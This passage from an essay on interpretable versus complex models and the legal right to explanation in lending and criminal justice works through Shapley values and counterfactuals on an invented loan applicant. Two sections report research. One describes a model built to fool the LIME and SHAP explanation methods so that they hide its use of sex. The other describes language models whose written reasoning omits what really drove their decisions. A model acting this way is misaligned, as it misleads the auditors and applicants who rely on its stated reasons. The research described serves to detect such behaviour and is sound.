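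Where the training data came from mattered more than the type of model. When Wang and colleagues trained conventional models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, the AUC for predicting any reoffending within two years was 3.5 to 6.0 points lower than for models trained locally. Interpretable models trained in Broward lost 4.6 to 12.0 points when tested in Kentucky. A court that bought a complex model from another state could easily do worse than one that made its own scorecard from local data.

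The accuracy limit of about 65 percent also depends partly on how researchers measure accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' Broward sample for violent crime, only 11 percent of people were arrested again for such a crime. COMPAS was right about 89 percent of the sample, but so is a model that predicts no arrests at all. In two other states, Lin and colleagues gave a logistic regression ten more facts about each person, including employment and drug use. The share of correct predictions hardly changed, but the model became better at ranking people by risk. In one of those states, the half it rated riskiest included 80 percent of the people who later went back to prison. This supports the objection of the criminologists Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues that Dressel and Farid's conclusions about risk assessment were too sweeping. However, the improvement came from adding data to a simple model,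 so it does not support complex ones.

*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, likewise found that logistic regression and random forests predict reoffending about equally well. This finding matters because Rudin, who co-wrote both the CORELS paper and Wang and colleagues' study, has spent much of her career arguing for interpretable models.

### The FICO challenge and Rudin's proposal

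In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, held a competition on explainable machine learning. It asked entrants to build a black-box model that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. Rudin writes that interpretable models predicted as well as the others on FICO's data, but she gives no figures. This example is closer to lending than COMPAS is, but it covers only one data set. On Taiwanese credit data, Kanziga and colleagues found that boosted trees did clearly better than plain logistic regression, though an additive model might have closed part of that gap.

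Rudin's claim that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones applies only to data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of late payments. She adds that readable models help developers to improve the data. She helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions. Researchers usually measure the trade-off on a fixed data set, which leaves out this benefit.

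Complexity can also lead to more data-entry errors. Rudin reports that typing mistakes are common in COMPAS questionnaires. If a clerk has a 1 percent chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 percent if the clerk enters only three answers.

Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations because they can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. She replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal record and other facts correlated with race. ProPublica's formula might therefore have misled a defendant into thinking that race had raised his score.

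According to Rudin, companies have a reason to prefer a black box even when it is no more accurate than a simple model, because nobody would pay for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. The incentive argument depends on developers choosing the most accurate model when they don't have to explain it. If Rudin is right, some of them choose whichever model is easiest to sell, and a duty to explain could push them towards a simpler model without reducing accuracy.

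Rudin thinks a right to explanation is too weak, because companies can satisfy it with poor explanations. She proposes that the law forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box when such a model existed would be liable. A milder version would let companies use black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

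By definition, the ban would not reduce accuracy, but its effect depends on what counts as equal accuracy. A one-point gap in AUC could easily be due to chance in Broward, which has fewer than 2,000 records, but a 0.7-point gap could be real in Kentucky, which has 250,000. Under a strict reading, a seller might then keep its black box for a tiny improvement. Someone also has to look for the interpretable model, and a seller has little reason to look hard. The reporting duty avoids the first problem, because customers and regulators would see both figures and could decide whether the difference justified a black box. A half-hearted search would still exaggerate the black box's advantage, although Rudin hopes companies would fear being caught.

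### Why a smaller choice of models can be just as good

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, do not try to define interpretability. They simply suppose that people consider some of the available models interpretable and that a developer has to choose from those. Let H be all the models, H<sub>I</sub> the interpretable ones among them, and R(h) the error rate of model h on future cases. Then

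min R(h) over all h in H ≤ min R(h) over all h in H<sub>I</sub>

The best model in H has an error rate no higher than that of the best interpretable model, because the best interpretable model is also in H. Suppose H contains three models with error rates of 18, 20 and 25 percent, and only the first is not interpretable. Requiring an interpretable model then raises the lowest achievable error rate by two percentage points. If the second model also had an error rate of 18 percent, the requirement would not raise it at all.

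Agarwal's *Trade-offs between Fairness and Interpretability* proves a stronger result, that under one formal definition of simplicity, every simple model has a more complex alternative that is both more accurate and fairer. For example, take the rule that predicts an arrest for everyone with more than three prior offences. If 60 percent of the 25-year-olds in this group reoffend but only 30 percent of the 60-year-olds do, a model that separates them will make fewer mistakes. The proof does not establish how large the improvement is, or whether a developer could find the better model with the data available.

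Finding it is the hard part, since developers do not know the true error rates. They choose the model that does best on the training data, and it may have done well partly by luck. So the error rate of the model they end up with has two parts:

error rate = error rate of the best model in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

A larger class usually reduces the first part and increases the second, because it offers more models that fit the training data by coincidence. Suppose the best interpretable model has an error rate of 20 percent and the best model overall has one of 18 percent. With 500 training cases, the extra error is 1 point for the interpretable models and 5 points for the larger class. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as the standard upper bounds do, the results are:

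| Training cases | Interpretable models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 + 1 = 21% | 18 + 5 = 23% |
| 2,000 | 20 + 0.5 = 20.5% | 18 + 2.5 = 20.5% |
| 50,000 | 20 + 0.1 = 20.1% | 18 + 0.5 = 18.5% |

Requiring a developer to use an interpretable model improves accuracy with 500 cases but reduces it by 1.6 percentage points with 50,000. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between interpretability and accuracy is possible, which would explain why researchers have reported such different results. They add that the extra error can shrink faster than this when the best complex model makes almost no mistakes, so the complex class may need fewer cases to become as accurate as the interpretable one.

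This suggests that a small bank with a few thousand past loans may lose nothing by using a scorecard. A company with as much data as Upstart can benefit from a complex model if it fits borrowers better. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for the largest lenders.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin has another reason to expect simple models to do well. Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

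Rashomon set = all models h with R(h) ≤ R(best model) + ε

Suppose boosted trees have an error rate of 20.0 percent, a neural network 20.3, a scorecard 20.8 and a short rule list 24. If ε is one percentage point, the set includes the scorecard but not the rule list. Rudin argues that when the data are noisy or limited, the set is often large and varied, so it probably contains a simple model. This is plausible, but all the good models could be complex. Researchers can now check this for some types of model. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every nearly optimal rule list instead of just the best one.

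Equally accurate models can still treat individuals differently. If two models are each wrong about 20 of 100 loan applicants, and 12 of those mistakes are the same, the models disagree about 16 people. A lender that switches to the simpler model changes the decision for those 16 applicants without changing overall accuracy. An applicant who is refused under one model, even with a clear explanation, might have got the loan under the other.

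A good simple model may also be hard to find. Suppose a lender wants a rule that refuses anyone who meets at least one of three descriptions, and each description combines several conditions, such as a short credit history and a recent late payment. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can reliably learn such rules in this form. A fast algorithm can learn an equivalent rule written as one long list of requirements, but the list is harder to read, because with five conditions in each description it could have 125 entries. Algorithms like CORELS show that exact searches can still work on real data of moderate size, though they take more skill and computing time than an ordinary black-box method.

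### The price of each added input

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They build a model in small steps, such as adding one input at a time, and ask how accurate the best model can be for a given number of steps. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy a developer gives up by stopping early.

One of their examples estimates a child's age from height and weight, both on a standardised scale. The model's average squared error is 2.04 if it uses neither input and 0.25 if it uses both. Their figures imply that the best model with height alone has an error of about 0.42, so height removes most of the error and adding weight reduces it relatively little further.

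The more accurate model is also harder to explain. Its formula, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, has only two numbers, but a parent could easily misread it as meaning that heavier children are younger, although weight increases with age. The minus sign is correct because, among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes in two areas of public policy. They measured explainability partly by whether people could predict a model's output. The interpretable models were not easier to understand, and there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The paper suggests that interpretable models have their own weaknesses, and that more information about a model may confuse people more. A developer who replaces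 a black box with a simpler, less accurate model may therefore not make it much easier for people to understand.

### Larger tests and foundation models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets. They tuned every method extensively, which took 68,500 runs. Tuning every method matters because, as Rudin complains, researchers often tune their own method carefully but not its competitors, and journals prefer papers that report large improvements. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This does not mean that additive models were the most accurate on every data set, and 20 public data sets may not resemble a large lender's records.

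A newer type of model, the tabular foundation model, may have reopened a gap. It is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that one such model, TabPFN, beat carefully tuned boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 rows.

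These are the small data sets on which simple models should have an advantage. Training on artificial tables seems to prepare the network for likely patterns, so coincidences in a small sample distort its predictions less. This could weaken the argument that a small bank loses nothing by using a scorecard. But nobody can read the result as a formula, because each prediction depends on the network's weights and the whole table of past cases.

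It is less clear how much less accurate a scorecard or additive model would now be. Hollmann and colleagues rescaled their main results so that the best method on each data set scored 1 and the worst scored 0. Suppose three methods reach AUCs of 0.780, 0.784 and 0.790. On this scale they score 0, 0.4 and 1, although the best ranks only one more pair in a hundred correctly than the worst. The comparison also left out the newer additive models. It is good evidence that TabPFN usually wins, but weak evidence of how much an applicant or lender would gain from it.

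### Images, text and sound

In a table, each column means something by itself, so a model can give points for three prior offences. A model receives a photograph as the brightness and colour of each pixel. A points table for a million pixels would be useless, because the same pixel can show part of a tumour in one scan and healthy tissue in the next. Sound recordings have the same problem, as do many texts, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images and that the choice of algorithm also matters for speech.

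She thinks such models can still be partly interpretable. Her group changed image-recognition networks so that they compare parts of a new picture with parts of pictures they were trained on. To identify a sparrow, the network might match the bird's head and throat with those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. The user can see which parts matched, and these matches determine the answer. The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals. But the networks also learn what counts as similar, so a user who sees that two throats match may not know whether the network relied on their colour, their shape or something in the background.

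Credit scores, fraud checks and customer ratings mostly use tabular data, so evidence from tabular data is the most relevant to the right to explanation. Recruitment is harder, because employers may use software to assess CVs and recorded interviews. An employer can turn each CV into columns for qualifications, years of experience and languages, and then use a scorecard, but this omits details that don't fit the columns, such as what the applicant achieved in each job. If a neural network fills in the columns, an applicant may also need to know why it recorded, for example, two years' freelance work as no experience.

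## Explaining a loan refusal by a complex model

A lender with millions of records may predict better with a complex model than with any scorecard. It could keep that accuracy and still meet a duty to explain if it can use a post-hoc method to tell refused applicants enough about the decision. The main methods are easiest to judge on a case small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She uses 80 percent of her card limit, has one late payment on record, and opened her oldest account two years ago. The lender's boosted-tree model puts her risk of default at 34 percent, and the lender refuses anyone above 18 percent. A reference applicant who uses 30 percent of the limit, has no late payments and opened an account ten years ago has a risk of 4 percent. The lender can run the model on every mixture of the two:

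| Values taken from the refused applicant | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 4% |
| Card use | 6% |
| Late payment | 14% |
| Young account | 6% |
| Card use and late payment | 20% |
| Card use and young account | 20% |
| Late payment and young account | 16% |
| All three | 34% |

Taken one at a time, her card use adds 2 points to the reference risk, her late payment 10 and her young account 2, which brings the risk to 18 percent. The other 16 points come from combinations of factors, mostly because heavy card use raises this model's risk estimate much more for someone who has only recently started to borrow.

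### Sharing out the blame

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. The best-known methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Here the inputs are the players, and the amount to be divided is the 30-point difference between 4 and 34 percent.

The calculation starts with the reference applicant and replaces one value at a time with the refused applicant's, noting how much the risk rises at each step. The size of each step depends on the order, so the method goes through every order and takes the average:

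| Order of replacement | Card use | Late payment | Young account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, late payment, account | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Card use, account, late payment | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Late payment, card use, account | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Late payment, account, card use | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Account, card use, late payment | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Account, late payment, card use | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **12** | **8** |

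In general, for n inputs,

share of input i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × (output with S and i − output with S alone)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The shares always add up to the whole difference, and an input that the model ignores gets nothing. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so software usually relies on samples or shortcuts. SHAP, the most widely used implementation, has a fast exact method for tree ensembles, but for other models it often has to approximate.

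The lender can now tell the applicant that her late payment counted most against her, then her card use, then her young account. This is true of the model, but it could easily mislead her. Without the late payment, her risk would be 20 percent and the lender would still refuse her. If she cut her card use to 30 percent, her risk would be 16 percent and she would get the loan, even though card use counted less against her. Shapley values do not depend on the threshold, and the averaging used to calculate them hides the fact that card use matters so much because her account is young.

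### The smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation answers the question that the shares leave open. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired output. The search minimises

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance from x to x′

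and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. To make different inputs comparable, the distance divides each change by how much that input typically varies among people.

Suppose the typical variation is 20 percentage points for card use and four years for account age. Most people have no late payments, so typical variation is no help there, and the developer decides to count one late payment as 1. Suppose also that the model treats an account as young until it is six years old, and that risk rises evenly with card use. Each of these changes would have got the applicant her loan:

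| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| No late payment, and card use of 72% | 1 + 8/20 = 1.4 |
| Six-year-old account, and card use of 63% | 4/4 + 17/20 = 1.85 |
| No late payment, and a six-year-old account | 1 + 4/4 = 2 |
| Card use of 35% | 45/20 = 2.25 |

The method would report the first. But she can't undo a late payment, and the second and third changes would take her years. She could make only the last change soon, and the method ranks it as the most distant. If the developer had counted a late payment as 2 instead of 1, the second counterfactual would have been the closest. All four statements are true, so the lender can choose which one to give her.

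Developers can forbid changes to certain inputs, or ask for several counterfactuals at once, as the tool DiCE does. Forbidding changes makes the advice more practical but can hide the model's use of those inputs. When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried their method on a model of law students' grades, some counterfactuals changed the student's race. Nobody can act on that, but it shows that the model uses race.

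Counterfactuals are nevertheless attractive to lenders. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that they take little computation, work with any model and don't require opening the black box. They are also intuitive, since children learn to reason about how past events could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks they might fit the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, where the Court suggested something similar.

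### When methods disagree

LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. In the example, if LIME only tries accounts between one and three years old, the model treats them all as young, so changing the account age doesn't affect the predicted risk. LIME would then give account age a weight of zero, although its Shapley value is 8 points. Both are right about the model, because LIME describes what happens near the applicant and Shapley values compare her with someone quite different. But only a notice based on Shapley values would mention her young account.

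Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had come across conflicts between explanation methods in their work. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data that included German loans and the COMPAS records. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and in what order. Practitioners had no principled way to settle these disagreements, and many used the method they liked best.

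The study most relevant to American credit notices is more encouraging. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models of varying complexity. Among other things, they examined whether the tools could find the reasons that lenders must give. In one test, they changed the inputs a tool had named and checked whether the applicant's predicted risk moved more than when they changed other inputs. Some tools reliably passed, for complex models as well as simple ones, but the tools varied in quality and none was best at every task.

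This may be enough for an American lender, whose notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal but need not explain how each one affected the decision. The test shows that the named inputs matter to the model, but other lists of reasons may also be defensible, and the applicant may still be refused after improving the inputs named.

### Explanations that hide a forbidden input

A dishonest lender can exploit how these methods work. To build an explanation, LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on artificial applicants, some of them implausible, such as one with a two-year-old account and a five-year-old late payment. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained a second model to tell artificial applicants from real ones. Their system decided by sex alone for real people in the German loan data, but switched to a harmless rule based on loan repayments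 relative to income whenever it recognised an artificial applicant.

The harmless rule produced most of the outputs that the explanation methods analysed, so the explanations tended to name repayments instead of sex. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. An auditor with access to the whole system could still detect it by changing only the sex in real applicants' data and running the system again, but a refused applicant who receives only the explanation cannot run this test.

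Counterfactuals can be manipulated too. In 2021 Slack and colleagues trained models on loan and crime data so that the counterfactuals for two groups seemed to require changes of about the same size. But when they altered people's starting data very slightly, one group got counterfactuals that were up to 20 times easier to achieve. A lender could use this to offer one group an easy route to approval while appearing fair to an auditor who checked only the unaltered data.

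### What popular methods cannot show about a wrong decision

Even an honest explanation may not help someone who believes the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates two aims that people often confuse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change, while someone who contests it thinks she would have repaid and wants evidence to get it overturned. Counterfactuals suit the first aim much better than the second.

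Legal scholars had hoped that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. For example, an applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is correct, this conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Their proofs cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule that nearly always produces the same decision.

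Suppose a second applicant in the invented example is like the first but uses 36 percent of her card limit. Her risk is just over 18 percent, and the lender refuses her. According to the counterfactual, she would have got the loan at 35 percent. She objects that two people who are so similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but it may be that both should be refused. Since most models make mistakes somewhere, her objection gives the lender little reason to change its decision about her.

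Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the data are wrong. If the lender recorded 80 percent card use because it counted a card she had closed, and the true figure is 30 percent, the model approves the loan once the figure is corrected. If the late payment is the mistake, correcting it leaves her at 20 percent and she is still refused. She can find out whether a correction matters only if the lender lets her run the model on the corrected data. Huang and Grote also find counterfactuals a poor way to detect errors in data or computation, and they suggest letting people test a limited number of their own what-if questions.

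Applicants could also bring facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Considering these facts makes sense in principle, because ideal predictions can't get worse on average when they use more evidence. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the two sides have to negotiate over how much it matters.

The third kind comes from the many equally good models that a lender could have used. Suppose a lender trains 20 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 13 refuse the applicant while 7 approve her. Either approval or refusal is the decision her data really warrant. If it is refusal, 7 of the 20 models are wrong, and if it is approval, 13 are. A model picked at random from the 20 therefore has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong about her:

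chance of error ≥ min (share that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender had no good reason to prefer the model it used. The lender could reply that most of the models give the same result. Still, she would learn that her refusal was close to arbitrary, which she could not have found out from Shapley values or a counterfactual.

None of this evidence depends on the model being simple. A lender can let people query a boosted-tree model as easily as a scorecard, and a scorecard, too, is usually one of many equally good ones the developer could have built. If courts interpreted the right to explanation as a right to evidence for contesting decisions, developers would have much less reason to simplify their models. Providing the evidence would cost lenders money and might expose their trade secrets, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge. They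 reply that if a lender can't support people who want to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) makes a related complaint about ordinary notices. An applicant refused for "insufficient credit history" has an explanation, but she cannot check the assessment or find out how the lender treated similar people. A scorecard would not solve this unless she could also see her data.

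### "Regulatory fiction"

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. Developers designed the methods behind them to find bugs in their own models, and lawyers who have tried these methods were unsure how to interpret the output. A lender that passes these explanations on to a customer formally complies with the law but leaves her no better able to act, which Górski calls "regulatory fiction".

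Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions, which they could do without revealing the inner workings of their models. A judge justifies a ruling by arguing from the facts and the rules to the result, and nobody expects her to report what happened in her brain. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score shouldn't do the equivalent. The bank should say what data it used, why they were relevant and how they led to the decision, in terms the customer can use to reply.

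The lender might write to the invented applicant that it considers heavy card use a sign of strain in someone who has borrowed for only two years, and that she would have got the loan if she had used about a third of her limit. This is more helpful than a list of three shares. But a sensible justification can still be untrue. If the model had refused her because of her postcode, the lender could send the same letter, and she would find it just as convincing. A false letter would not meet the CJEU's standard, so somebody still has to check the justification against the model, probably with the same technical methods that Górski wants to keep away from customers.

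Górski reports, based on earlier research and his own experience, that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. He adds that banks value these models mainly because their own staff, rather than customers, can understand and improve them, which makes this weaker support for the incentive argument. He also thinks that organisations have much less motivation to explain their systems when no law requires it.

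*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that the law demands reasons largely to discipline the people who decide. An official who must write down her reasons will think harder and may decide differently, but a model's output doesn't change because someone will later explain it. On this view, the remaining effect of explanations is to make decisions easier to accept, which mostly benefits the decision-maker and makes manipulation a serious risk. This is a good point about individual decisions, but it overlooks the people who choose the model. They know in advance that they will have to explain it, and the incentive argument is about how they respond.

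### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to tell companies which method to use. They rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether an explanation names only inputs that influenced the output, whether it stays the same when irrelevant details change, and whether it is short. They then weight the properties by how strongly each article of the AI Act seems to require them. For Article 86, the one that gives people a right to an explanation, SHAP comes first:

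(faithfulness 1.0 + robustness 0.8 + brevity 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.8

Anchors follows SHAP with 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which summarises a model in rules, scores 0.67. These gaps behind SHAP mean little. By the same formula, the counterfactual tool DiCE also scores 0.67, and LIME scores only 0.4. DiCE loses most on stability, because its search can produce different counterfactuals on each run.

The ratings are the three researchers' judgements. ChatGPT proposed the first version, and the researchers changed every score after reviewing the literature. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's perfect scores for faithfulness apply only to exact Shapley values, and even exact values can mislead someone who wants to know what to do, as they did the invented applicant.

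Lenders may have little need for this ranking. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for consumer loans. That directive does not specify how closely the explanation must match the model.

Other researchers are less confident that any current method is good enough. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with several areas of European law and found that each area requires different properties. The methods did not fully meet any area's requirements, especially for correctness and for indicating how certain an explanation is. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research trying to connect the law with these methods mostly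 fails to do so.

Part of the trouble is that explainability researchers seldom define their goals. *Position* (2026), a survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, found that 77 percent proposed a new method but only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Lawyers don't supply a clear standard either. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR.

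### When the model writes its own reasons

A lender could give a language model the application, bank statements and a letter from the applicant, and ask for a decision with reasons. The model would produce reasons that anyone can read, but it would generate them in much the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what determined the decision.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached a decision by changing one detail, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention that detail. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and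 DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and exam questions are unlike loan applications.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several language models screen job applicants whose CVs differed only in details that suggested race or sex. When the instructions included realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

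Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden influences in hiring, university admissions and loan approval. Their software proposes details that might matter, generates pairs of applications that differ in only one of them, and flags any detail that shifts decisions without appearing among the model's reasons. Besides sex and race, it found influences that nobody had thought to test, such as how formally an applicant writes. If such a detail counted against an applicant, a lender that copied the model's stated reasons into a refusal letter would leave it out.

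The same kind of test can produce a truthful explanation. If a language model refuses an application in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 40 after the lender rewrites the applicant's letter in formal English without changing the facts, the writing style affects the decision. But this counterfactual only describes a change in the probability of refusal, and there are endless ways to rewrite a letter. A developer who had to give exact reasons would find a language model harder to defend than boosted trees, which at least have a fixed list of inputs.

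Górski suggests that language models could turn the output of technical methods into readable justifications for customers, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. The language model doesn't make the decision, so the lender can compare its text with what the credit model did. Without that check, the language model could make an inaccurate explanation more persuasive.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

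Whether developers have to simplify their models depends on how closely the law requires an explanation to match the model. If courts accept any list of plausible reasons, a lender can produce one for any model with almost no effort, so the duty to explain gives it no reason to accept lower accuracy. Applicants would gain little, because the real reason could be missing from the list.

A somewhat stricter court might require everything the lender tells an applicant to be true of the model it used. This would rule out rough approximations of the model and unchecked reasons from a language model. A lender using boosted trees could still comply by giving a counterfactual, such as telling the invented applicant that the model would have approved the loan if card use had been 35 percent.

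The law would again favour simpler models if it required the lender to explain completely how the applicant's data led to the result. With three inputs, the table of eight mixtures comes close to a complete explanation. With 30 inputs that each take only two values, the same table would have more than a billion rows, while a scorecard would need about 60. No applicant could use the larger table, and any summary short enough to read would leave out combinations that decide some people's cases. The lender would therefore have to switch to a simpler model, however much less accurate it was.

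The present law seems to lie between these extremes. Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 as requiring faithful but not complete explanations, which is close to the CJEU's standard under the GDPR. The German ruling goes further by requiring SCHUFA to explain its weights. A lender can keep its complex model if Shapley values count as weights, but it will have a strong incentive to simplify if courts reject them for concealing how the inputs combine.

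## What a rule requiring simple models would cost

A court that demanded a complete explanation of every refusal would in effect require simple models. Prediction benchmarks give some idea of how much accuracy might be lost, but they don't measure the effects on profits, prices and fairness, or show whether a regulator could achieve its aims with smaller losses. Four studies by economists, computer scientists and marketing researchers examine these questions.

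### A regulator who can read only a summary

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a lender who wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible and a regulator who also wants accurate predictions but dislikes it when ethnic minorities get lower scores on average. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to read, so the regulator sees only a linear formula with a few variables that approximates the model's predictions.

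The regulator can either make the lender use a short formula and dictate every number in it, or allow any model whose summary has the numbers the regulator wants.

As an example of the second policy, suppose the summary shows that the lender's model lowers the predicted risk of default by 2 percentage points for every extra €1,000 of credit limit on an applicant's existing cards. Minority applicants tend to have lower limits, so the regulator allows a reduction of only 0.5 points. The lender then adds 1.5 points of risk for every €1,000 an applicant's limit is above the average, and subtracts 1.5 points for every €1,000 it is below. The predicted risk for an applicant €2,000 below the average therefore falls by 3 points. The rest of the model stays the same, including the way it combines factors.

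Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the two parties disagree about the ideal model, the regulator should allow complex models if

error of the best short summary of the disagreement < error of the best short version of the regulator's ideal model

Repayment depends on hundreds of details, so a short formula predicts it poorly. The disagreement may involve only a few variables, in which case a short summary can describe most of it. Requiring simple models makes sense for the regulator only if the disagreement is very large or hard to summarise, or if a short formula predicts almost as well as a long one.

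The choice of summary also matters. A general summary uses the variables that best predict repayment, such as past late payments, while a targeted summary uses those most informative about the disagreement. Here, those are the variables that best predict who belongs to a minority, such as the average card limit.

To test this, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit files, each with 518 variables, of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They estimated ethnicity from names and addresses. They trained boosted trees on 80 percent of the files and tested them on the rest, approving everyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying. The simple model was a linear formula with five variables. The table shows the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and what happened (1 for repaid, 0 for default). Predicting the average chance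 of repayment for everyone would score about 0.13.

| Policy | Squared error | Approval rate of the majority minus that of minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no check | 0.0934 | 4.55 points |
| Any model, general summary checked | 0.1025 | 0.87 points |
| Any model, targeted summary checked | 0.1031 | 0.04 points |
| Five variables, lender chooses the numbers | 0.1103 | 1.79 points |
| Five variables, regulator chooses the numbers | 0.1142 | 1.00 points |

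With either check, the complex model predicted better than both simple models and had a smaller approval gap. It predicted somewhat worse than the unchecked model, but that loss of accuracy came from narrowing the gap, not from producing the summary itself.

A second test concerned a regulator who worries about recessions, and its results show the harm that the incentive argument implies. In good times, the lender's simple five-variable model approved 63 percent of the people who went on to default, while its unrestricted complex model approved 53 percent. The simple model also approved slightly fewer of the people who repaid, 88.2 percent instead of 89.7 percent.

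However, five variables is very few. SCHUFA's new score has twelve criteria, and conventional scorecards often have more. A linear formula with all 518 variables had a squared error of 0.0959, so about 85 percent of the simple model's extra error came from discarding variables and the rest from not using trees. Logistic regression on all the variables ranked pairs correctly almost as often as boosted trees did, with a difference of less than one pair in a hundred. Nobody could read a formula with 518 terms, but a scorecard with 20 or 30 might lose much less accuracy than the table suggests. Blattner and colleagues report, though, that the complex models kept their advantage when the simple model was allowed ten or twenty variables.

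The version of the theory that Blattner and colleagues solve also assumes an unusually well-informed regulator, which knows as much about borrowers as the lender does and can work out exactly which numbers the summary should contain. The summary is meant for the regulator. A refused applicant who saw its five numbers would learn how the model behaves on average, but might still not know why the lender refused her.

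### A marketing policy that fits in a sentence

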